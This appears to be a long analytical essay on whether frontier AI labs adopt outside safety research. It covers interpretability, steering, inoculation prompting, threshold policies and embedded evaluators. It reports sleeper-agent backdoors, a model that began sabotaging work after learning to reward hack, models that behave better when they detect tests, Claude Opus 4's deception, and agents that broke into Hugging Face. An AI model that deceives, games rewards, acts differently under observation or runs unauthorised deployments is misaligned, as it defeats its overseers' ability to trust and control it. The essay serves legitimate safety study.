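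Now imagine that a campaign group proposes requiring labs to prove mathematically that a model will be safe before they train it. The proposal comes from a critic, and few of the lab's engineers have written a formal proof about software. The demand is clear, but it includes no code or method. The proof would have to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows how to write such a proof for models as large as those that frontier labs train. Until someone does, the rule would stop the lab from training new models, which would ruin its business.

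Every property in the table counts against this proposal, so the theories strongly predict that the lab won't adopt it. Because they all predict this, a refusal would be almost no evidence about which theory is right. Ignorance, pride or self-interest would each lead the lab to refuse, and so would a sound judgment that the rule is unworkable.

A smaller version of the idea would make a better test. The campaign group could ask the lab to prove only that the software controlling its AI agents never lets them delete files outside a certain folder. Engineers can write such proofs for programs of modest size, and customers would welcome the result, so self-interest is a less likely reason to refuse. The main remaining obstacles would be the staff's unfamiliarity with formal proof and their opinion of the campaign group. If the lab ignored the group's request but accepted the same request from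 a friendly university, unfamiliarity couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Signs of each reason for refusal

Each of the five reasons for not using an idea should leave some evidence, though other things can produce the same evidence.

| Reason | Sign to look for | What else could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cannot understand the idea | Staff get basic points wrong or can't make the method work, and uptake follows once someone from the field joins | The new employee brought influence as well as knowledge |
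| It dislikes the source | Staff demand more proof from outsiders than from colleagues who make the same claim | Staff know from experience which colleagues are reliable |
| It never gives the idea attention | The people whose work it affects haven't heard of it, and it moves once someone passes it on to them | The person who passed it on was too senior to ignore |
| It finds the idea unprofitable | Staff praise the idea but drop it when it would slow the product, and uptake follows a new law or a fall in cost | The method had a defect that appeared only in the finished product |
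| It rightly judges the idea bad | Staff name a specific fault, and independent researchers find the same fault | The authors carried out a good idea badly |

If three labs test a method and all drop it, the method may not work, or it may work but cost all of them money. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it might seem. Independent researchers who would lose nothing if labs adopted the method are better judges of whether it works, provided they can test it on a similar model.

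The best clue to why a lab long ignored an idea is often what changed just before the lab began to use it. Suppose a lab does nothing with the university's detector for 18 months and then installs it. If a law had just made labs liable for deceptive answers, the detector probably hadn't been profitable enough before. If the lab had just hired one of the detector's developers, it becomes more likely that the lab hadn't understood it. A public scandal about a deceptive chatbot would be harder to interpret, because it would both draw attention to the detector and make it more profitable to use.

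Outsiders can see laws, prices and some hiring, but they can rarely see what staff said about a paper or whether anyone opened it. They can therefore recognize an unprofitable idea more easily than they can recognize prejudice or inattention. If they rely only on public evidence, they will tend to conclude too often that a lab passed over an idea for financial reasons.

### Is this just "labs adopt what is cheap and useful"?

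A skeptic could object that the predictions are obvious, because anyone would expect a company to prefer ideas that cost little and improve its product, even without a theory of organizational learning.

The objection is right about two of the six predictions. Ordinary economics already predicts that labs will prefer cheap methods and methods that help the product, so confirming this would not support either of the main theories. The objection also has some force for ideas that are close to machine learning or come with code, since these may simply be cheaper to adopt.

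How much work it takes to apply an outside method depends on what a lab's staff already know. A method from formal verification might take one lab a week to apply and another a year, because only the first has specialists in the field. A skeptic who says labs adopt whatever takes the least work therefore still relies on the theory of absorptive capacity to explain why the two labs act differently. The theory also implies that the gap between them should shrink when outsiders turn the method into a tool that needs no special knowledge. For example, the lab with specialists might test 60 percent of the relevant papers and the other lab 15 percent, while both test about 70 percent of ready-made tools. If the gap were just as wide for tools, something other than understanding would have to explain it.

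The prediction about sources is even harder to reduce to cost and usefulness. Changing the author's name on a proposal doesn't change what the method costs or does, but it can change how likely staff think it is to work, because a good reputation is evidence. A fair experiment would therefore tell staff that every author has an equally good record. If they still rated the proposal lower when it came from a rival, a skeptic could call their wounded pride a cost. But if "cost" includes every reason people have for refusing, no refusal could count against the claim that labs adopt what is cheap and useful.

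Both theories also predict, through lockout and the NIH attitude, that labs will sometimes pass over ideas that would have saved them money. This would rarely happen if labs simply adopted whatever was cheap and useful. These mistakes should be more common in fields the lab has abandoned and among ideas that compete with its own engineers' designs.

A researcher could test this on a sample of, say, 200 outside safety methods. Engineers would estimate what each method would cost to apply and how much it would improve the product. They shouldn't know which methods labs had used, because people tend to think that whatever a company adopted must have been useful. The researcher would then check whether closeness to the lab's expertise and the identity of the source helped predict uptake beyond those estimates. If they didn't, the skeptic would be right that cost and usefulness are enough.

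## Which outside research methods have labs put to use?

Nobody appears to have rated a large set of outside safety methods and then checked which ones frontier labs adopted. Researchers have mostly counted papers, patents and citations, because these are public. The counts give a rough idea of what labs know about, but finding out whether a lab used a particular method requires tracing it from its first publication into the lab.

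### What labs publish and what they cite

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent were on better ways to train models with human feedback, and 24 percent were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Only two were on "safety by design", which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave. If firms learn most easily from work close to what they already know, these labs should find outside work on feedback much easier to take in than outside work on proofs.

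The count of lab papers, which ended in July 2024, included none on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. Redwood Research had set out its approach to the problem only seven months earlier, in December 2023, so the absence doesn't mean the labs had rejected the idea. The count also left out papers with an outsider as first author unless a lab had put them on its website, so it missed some joint projects.

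In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, or bad medical and financial advice. The share for universities was just 6 percent, so a lab looking for academic research on these risks wouldn't have found much more.

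Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. These citations show that others use the labs' research, but they don't measure how much the labs use outside research. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, similarly found that AI papers with a company co-author attract more citations and more attention online. They also describe an earlier study in which academic papers mentioned fashionable topics about two years later than company papers did. An outside method that a lab adopts may therefore build on something the lab published first.

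*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that most AI firms did little or no research on responsible AI, and that company patents rarely built on such research. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that a firm needs its own research to use other people's, the first finding could help explain the second. But patents may miss some of the ways companies use this research, because much of it, such as a study of how a biased product harms people, doesn't lead to an invention a company would patent.

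Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, checked 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 for citations in American patents and for code repositories on GitHub. Patents cited 97 of the papers, or 5.6 percent. About half of the papers had a repository, but this figure is hard to interpret. The researchers had added thousands of papers to their original pool because code for them was available, and a repository may contain only code that nobody but the paper's authors has used.

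They report that a paper takes about a year on average to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. The patent figure must be an extrapolation, since even the oldest papers had been out for only about seven years when the data ended. It probably means that, at the rate patents were citing these papers, fewer than half would be cited by a patent within eight years.

### Why a citation is a poor measure of use

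The most valuable kind of uptake may leave no citation, because an engineer who installs a published filter in a chatbot doesn't normally write a paper about it. A lab may also avoid describing its training methods in a patent because competitors would read it. But researchers also cite papers for many reasons, including to say that a method failed or to satisfy a reviewer. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by intent, using words such as "extension" and "use", but dropped the idea because they had no reliable way to check the results.

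Citations are better evidence that a lab has noticed an outside method than that it has used it. If a lab's paper compares its own method in detail with an outside one, somebody at the lab has read the outside paper and probably tested the method. Showing that the lab used the method on a publicly available model requires a statement from the lab. The best place to look for one is usually the system card, a document published with a new model that describes how the lab tested it and what it found.

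The four methods below vary widely in how close they are to the labs' ordinary work. Whether each counts as uptake also depends on whether the lab's own staff came up with it independently.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers. Researchers would like each number to stand for one thing, such as "this text is in French", but a single number usually reflects many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list as features that are easier to interpret.

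If $x$ is the list of numbers, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern, $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present, and $b$ is a constant. There may be 1,000 numbers in $x$ but 30,000 patterns. Researchers train the autoencoder to minimize both the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ and a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so the autoencoder describes each word with only a few patterns. Researchers then look at the text that activates each pattern and try to say what the pattern means.

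The idea of describing data with a few patterns from a large set comes from research on vision in the 1990s. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Berkeley and Facebook, used a form of it to study a language model. Anthropic discussed the approach in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022, and three months later researchers at Conjecture, a London start-up, published early results with sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues, who were mostly independent researchers, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models in September 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed about three weeks later.

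The three-week gap is far too short for Anthropic to have copied the September paper. Its staff may have learned something from Conjecture's results, but they already had the general idea, so for Anthropic this was mostly parallel discovery.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide better evidence of uptake, because the main results came from outside both companies. Google DeepMind published an improved autoencoder design in April 2024. In June, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao reported training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, so the company was taking the method seriously.

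In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users whose phrasing the detector had not seen in training. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's original numbers, worked better than detectors built on the autoencoder's features, particularly on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for exploring what a model has learned. Google DeepMind released another collection of sparse autoencoders in December 2025.

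The lab seems to have judged correctly that the method was bad for this particular job. The team named a specific fault, and others had found something similar. *AxBench* (2025), by a group at Stanford, found that simple alternatives beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at steering a model. Prejudice against outside methods is an unlikely explanation, because linear probes also came from outside, from a university group in Montreal, and the team had itself spent more than a year working on the method it criticized.

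Anthropic used the method for a different purpose. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how staff used sparse autoencoders before release to see which features had grown stronger during training. Some of these features were related to recognizing artificial situations, which mattered because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Two months later, Anthropic reported similar work on Claude Opus 4.5. I would count this as use because sparse autoencoders are meant for examining models, even though they didn't change what either model did for customers.

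### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it is running. To make a model more honest, for example, researchers record its internal numbers as it processes honest and dishonest statements. They subtract the average for the dishonest statements from the average for the honest ones to get a direction, $v$. As the model writes, they replace its internal numbers $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model's behavior stays the same, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

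Subramani and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, published a way to find such directions in 2022. In May 2023 Alexander Turner and several others, none of them working on it for a frontier lab, showed that a single pair of words could give a direction. Adding the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" made a small model finish an angry sentence affectionately. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* followed in December 2023, with Turner and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger among its authors.

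The method then moved into labs, largely with the people who had developed it. Turner went to Google DeepMind, and Monte MacDiarmid, another author of the May 2023 work, went to Anthropic. Nina Rimsky, the first author of the December paper, also joined Anthropic. This is a clearer case of outside work entering a lab than sparse autoencoders are, and it happened more through hiring and joint projects than through people reading papers.

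At Google DeepMind, Turner and colleagues tested steering on Gemini 1.5, one of the company's commercial models. At first it improved scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10 percent without much harm to the model's other abilities. But on a newer version of Gemini, asking the model to be truthful worked much better than before. Steering no longer beat that simpler method, and they ended the project. Neither of the main theories explains this outcome, because the person in charge understood steering as well as anyone and had personal reasons to want it to succeed.

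Anthropic has applied steering to models of the kind it sells several times. In May 2024, in a demonstration that lasted about a day, it let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into almost every conversation because staff had turned up a feature for it. *Evaluating Feature Steering*, published that October, reported that steering the same model sometimes changed its social biases but also had unintended effects. The more important use was in testing the safety of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff suppressed features that responded to artificial situations and repeated some of the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that part of its good behavior had depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

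Steering has thus become a tool for testing models before release. No frontier lab is known to use it regularly to control what a model says to customers. Labs may have little reason to use it that way, because written instructions are easier to check and change and often work as well or better.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the only training data available teach a model something bad along with something good. Coding examples, for instance, might teach a model to write working Python but also to cheat on tests. Inoculation prompting is a simple way to get the good part without the bad. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "write code that passes only the given test", and they leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default.

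Two groups published the method in October 2025. One group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), came mainly from University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, and included a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. In the simplest experiment in their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally this made the model answer other questions in Spanish and capitals too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

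They then turned to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general bad behavior across three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. Some instructions could also undo the protection. For example, telling a model trained this way on insecure code that it wrote secure code could bring the general bad behavior back, for reasons nobody understood.

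The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), came from Anthropic, its fellowship program for outside researchers, Redwood Research and other organizations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they worked with small models that anyone can download. When they trained one entirely on solutions that cheated, each of their four inoculation instructions made it cheat less than ordinary training did. With two of them, it wrote correct solutions more often than before training, presumably because it had learned to follow instructions and write proper code. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

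An instruction generally worked better in training if it made the model misbehave before training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Engineers can use this test to choose quickly among candidate instructions, though it failed with a model that couldn't yet follow instructions. Small changes in wording also mattered. When a model was trained on examples that praised users' math, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it less inclined to flatter users, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

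It is hard to say whether the idea came from inside or outside Anthropic, because people in these groups evidently talked to each other. Tan and colleagues describe the other paper as concurrent work and thank Samuel Marks, one of its Anthropic authors, for comments on theirs. Wichers, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, who co-wrote the other paper, had also worked with Turner on a closely related method for reinforcement learning.

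Earlier clues came from outside Anthropic and from work connected to it. The 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment, which Tan co-authored, had found that training on insecure code did much less damage if the user in the training examples asked for the code for a class. Tan and colleagues interpret this as an accidental inoculation. *Persona Vectors* (2025), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship program, similarly used activation steering to push a model toward a bad trait during training, so that the training itself put less pressure on the model to acquire it.

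Anthropic took up inoculation prompting very quickly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They had let a model learn to cheat in some of the coding tasks used to train Claude, and found that it became dishonest and sometimes sabotaged work in other situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is inoculation prompting, cut this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. Anthropic said it had started using a form of the method when training Claude.

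The October papers had studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so Anthropic had to extend the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It could hardly have done all this in the month or so between the papers, so work inside and outside the lab must have overlapped. I would therefore call the method a joint discovery that Anthropic used on a deployed model, rather than an outside idea that it adopted. The evidence that Anthropic uses the method is its own statement, in which it didn't say how much difference the method makes to Claude.

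### Logical induction

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealized agents, imaginary reasoners with far more computing power than any real machine. In its best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet had time to prove or disprove.

Ordinary probability theory gives little help because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A perfect logician would know whether the trillionth digit of pi after the decimal point is a 7, but someone who hasn't done the calculation should give that a probability of about 10 percent.

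Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in such statements. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability that it is. The reasoner sets new prices each day. The prices are good enough if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy, and who can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits. This rules out prices that keep following a pattern a fast program could spot and exploit. The researchers proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists and that its probabilities have many attractive properties, such as settling down over time, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

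No frontier lab is known to have used logical induction in building or testing a model. MIRI published the work two years before it decided to keep most new results internal, so secrecy can't be the reason. The labs also had people who could understand it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on idealized agents. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, co-wrote a paper in this area with two MIRI researchers in 2016. Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. At least a few people at these labs very likely knew the result, so it probably reached the first stage of uptake.

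Most engineers at a lab couldn't follow the proofs, but even if they could, they would have had no practical method to apply. I think this explains why labs didn't use the work better than ignorance or dislike of MIRI does. A MIRI researcher might reply that the theory was supposed to clarify what good reasoning is, and that labs will regret skipping this step. That may be right, but it is an argument about what labs should study, and the theory still gave them no method they could have used.

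Labs did take up some related ideas after researchers turned them into experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, Garrabrant and others, 2019) argued in words and diagrams that training might produce a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a certain trigger appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The 2019 argument was much less mathematical than logical induction, and it led to something a machine-learning team could test.

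### Scoring the predictions

| Method | Early outside publication | Early lab publication | Use on a deployed model | How it travelled | Furthest stage known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2021 and December 2022 | October 2023 | Checks on Claude before release | Parallel discovery, then copying between labs | Used at Anthropic; tested at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
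| Activation steering | 2022 and May 2023 | December 2023, jointly | Checks on Claude before release, and a one-day demonstration | Joint projects and hiring | Used at Anthropic; tested at Google DeepMind |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025, with an earlier clue | October 2025, jointly | Training of Claude | Overlapping groups and a joint project | Used at Anthropic |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None known | None known | Staff who knew the field | Probably noticed |

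The table below gives a rough score for each property that should affect uptake.

| Property | Sparse autoencoders | Activation steering | Inoculation prompting | Logical induction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runnable as code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in practice |
| Aimed at a problem the lab already has | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cheap to apply | No | Yes | Yes | No |
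| Useful to the product | Not much | Not much | Yes | No |
| From a rival or critic | Yes, for OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No | No | Partly |

Labs' use of the four methods follows the order the theories predict. The method with the most in its favor was used almost immediately to train a commercial model, and labs have not used the method with the least. The other two fall in between because labs use them to examine models but not to control them.

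Someone who assumed only that labs adopt methods that are easy to apply and useful would have predicted nearly the same order. Inoculation prompting takes one extra sentence per training example and helps produce a model that customers can trust. Logical induction requires too much computation to be practical and wouldn't improve a product. In this sample, methods closer to machine learning also tend to be easier to apply and more useful, so one can't tell which of these factors mattered. An easy and useful method from a distant field, such as a checklist from hospital safety, would be a more informative case.

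Hindsight may bias the scores, because anyone who knows that Anthropic trains Claude with inoculation prompting will tend to say that it addressed a problem the lab already had. The four cases also can't show how often labs take in outside methods. Three are well known partly because labs worked on them, and a method that every lab ignored would be hard to find. The fourth, logical induction, was a likely failure from the start. Anthropic also publishes unusually long system cards, so its lead over the other two labs may only reflect how much it discloses.

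No lab in these cases simply read a stranger's paper and put the method into a product. Steering arrived with its inventors, and inoculation prompting developed among people who already knew each other. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's view that much of the knowledge needed to use an idea is in people's heads. The same pattern would also appear if labs only paid attention to people they know, in which case an equally good method from a stranger might have gone unread.

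### Did rivalry slow anything down?

Of the four methods, sparse autoencoders are the best test of whether labs resist a competitor's ideas. Google DeepMind published an improved version about six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, and OpenAI did so after about eight. Both labs were open about the source and treated Anthropic's work as the standard to beat. Neither showed any sign of a not-invented-here attitude at the testing stage, and how easy the method was to understand seems to have mattered much more than rivalry.

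The prediction was that rivalry would hinder adoption later, when engineers had to put the method to use. Google DeepMind did stop short of using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, but its test results are enough to explain why. OpenAI kept using them for research, and in 2025 its staff found features in GPT-4o that helped explain emergent misalignment, which outsiders had discovered. OpenAI's use was still research, though, and one method with real faults can't show what the labs would have done with a rival's method that worked.

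Rivalry may also be weaker among safety researchers than among their employers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to work at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who had worked at Google and OpenAI. People who have had the same colleagues and go to the same conferences may not think of each other as competitors. An engineer who has spent her career on one company's products might be more likely to see people at other companies that way.

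Inoculation prompting could be a better test, because it takes few resources and seems to work, and Anthropic has said that it uses the method. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind tested it and got equally good results but didn't train their released models with it, neither the resources required nor a lack of understanding would explain that choice well. Outsiders could check this only if the labs disclosed what they had tested.

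## Have labs adopted outside tests and rules that bind them?

A lab gives up very little by adding a sentence to its training examples. Other outside proposals would require much more, such as pausing a model's training until its safeguards are ready, or letting outsiders examine the model before customers can use it. It is hard to tell whether a lab has really adopted such a rule until following it means giving up something the lab wants, because before then a lab that means to keep its promise will act the same as one that doesn't.

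### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

The most common rule of this kind ties a lab's safeguards to what its models can do. The lab names a dangerous ability in advance, along with the protections it would need if a model had it, and then tests its models at set points. If a model has the ability, the lab must put those protections in place before going further, and must stop if it can't.

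Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy has two levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had written one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the 12 policies.

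| Element | Policies that include it (out of 12) |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |

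Every company kept the right to revise its policy, but only eight said when they would stop developing a model. Almost every company promises to protect its models from theft, perhaps because this also protects its own property, though it is expensive. Thorough testing is the least common element. It takes staff time and makes it more likely that a model will cross a threshold.

This pattern fits the prediction that firms prefer rules that place little burden on them. But it comes mostly from companies outside the leading group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had all nine elements, while xAI, for instance, lacked three. The counts cover only what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they did.

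Few outside ideas have reached as many AI companies as quickly as threshold policies. It helped that the policies rely on model tests that machine-learning engineers already know how to run, and that they came from an organization the labs had worked with. They were also easy to sign, because a promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous requires almost nothing of a company while its models are far from dangerous. Most of the burden comes years later, when a model gets close to a threshold.

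### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The new version relies on a roadmap of planned safety work and on published Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. It drops the pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor and Transformer covered the change.

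Anthropic argued that a pause by one company may make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the developer that stopped can no longer study the most capable models or influence how people use them.

One reply is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A pause would always have let them catch up or pull ahead, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold anyway. If it lapses whenever a rival is close, it will lapse just when labs are tempted to cut corners. A pause by Anthropic alone might do little good, but Anthropic might still have been wrong to promise one that other people relied on.

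After the rewrite, Anthropic still tests its models and publishes its reasoning about thresholds, but it removed the part of the idea that could have stopped the company's work. Uptake of that part declined, while uptake of the rest stayed routine.

Threshold policies also have some legal force now. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. These rules make it harder for a lab to ignore its own policy. But under the Californian provision, a developer still chooses its thresholds and can lawfully rewrite a commitment that it would otherwise break.

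### Who tested what before release

METR tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude 2 for Anthropic in the first half of 2023, before either company released its model. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) found that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since then. Only Google DeepMind said it had recently shared an unreleased model with an outside evaluator, apparently the British government's AI safety institute. The evaluator got the version with its safety filters on and couldn't fine-tune it.

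Anthropic had said that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be difficult to provide, but he couldn't see why it would be hard to give evaluators the version of the model customers would get, plus one without filters.

Outside testing soon picked up again, though METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version. By 2025 testers were getting access earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. They received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or evaded oversight,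 whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* added an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release versions.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, explained that no single team can explore every useful way of testing a model. That reasoning is the opposite of a not-invented-here attitude, although the results came too late to affect either company's decision to release its models.

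Releases that changed because of an outside test are much harder to find. The best-known candidate is Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025, found that it deceived people unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version and wrote in the system card that further training had largely fixed the underlying problem. Apollo's finding seems to have mattered, but Anthropic might have found and fixed the problem without it. The advice was also easy to accept, because Anthropic could still release the model after improving it.

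Anthropic let METR examine its arguments about risk as well as its models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging human efforts was very low, though not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had been using since February.

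The next review was less favorable. In May, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's report said about the risk that AI might speed up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

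### The breach of July 2026

In the same month, METR published a broader warning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it information about the AI agents they used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. METR didn't think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down, but it expected that to change within months.

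Two months later, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This was a very public failure of control, though not quite the danger METR had described. Zahra and George call this kind of event an activation trigger.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI was willing to host an outside investigation, but the investigators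 had too little time to check much of the evidence themselves.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the usual form of outside testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses a model, and an outsider who sees only the model can't assess them. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument doesn't depend on its being neutral.

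On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent auditors or evaluators.

The timing suggests the breach helped cause these promises. METR's warning in May had given the labs similar reasons to want outside scrutiny but led to no comparable pledge. The labs also turned to organizations they already knew, as one would expect if a trigger makes a company look for outside help without giving it new expertise.

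But the breach can't be the whole explanation. METR's access had been growing for a year, and Anthropic made its promise first although the agents were OpenAI's. Anthropic also had its own incident to respond to, having recently disclosed that its models had got into other organizations' systems during tests. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also connects Amodei's essay with the departure of researchers who had publicly warned about the technology. These events happened within a few months, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed.

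### Evaluators inside the labs

On October 15, about five weeks after the promise, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of three of these arrangements show how much the meaning of "embedded" can vary.

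| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models; selected tests and records |
| Publication | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

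OpenAI's other two partners are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inside of models. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. If so, Goodfire's findings may be more likely than the other three partners' to change how OpenAI trains its models, because they target its problems so closely, but they would also do the least to inform the public.

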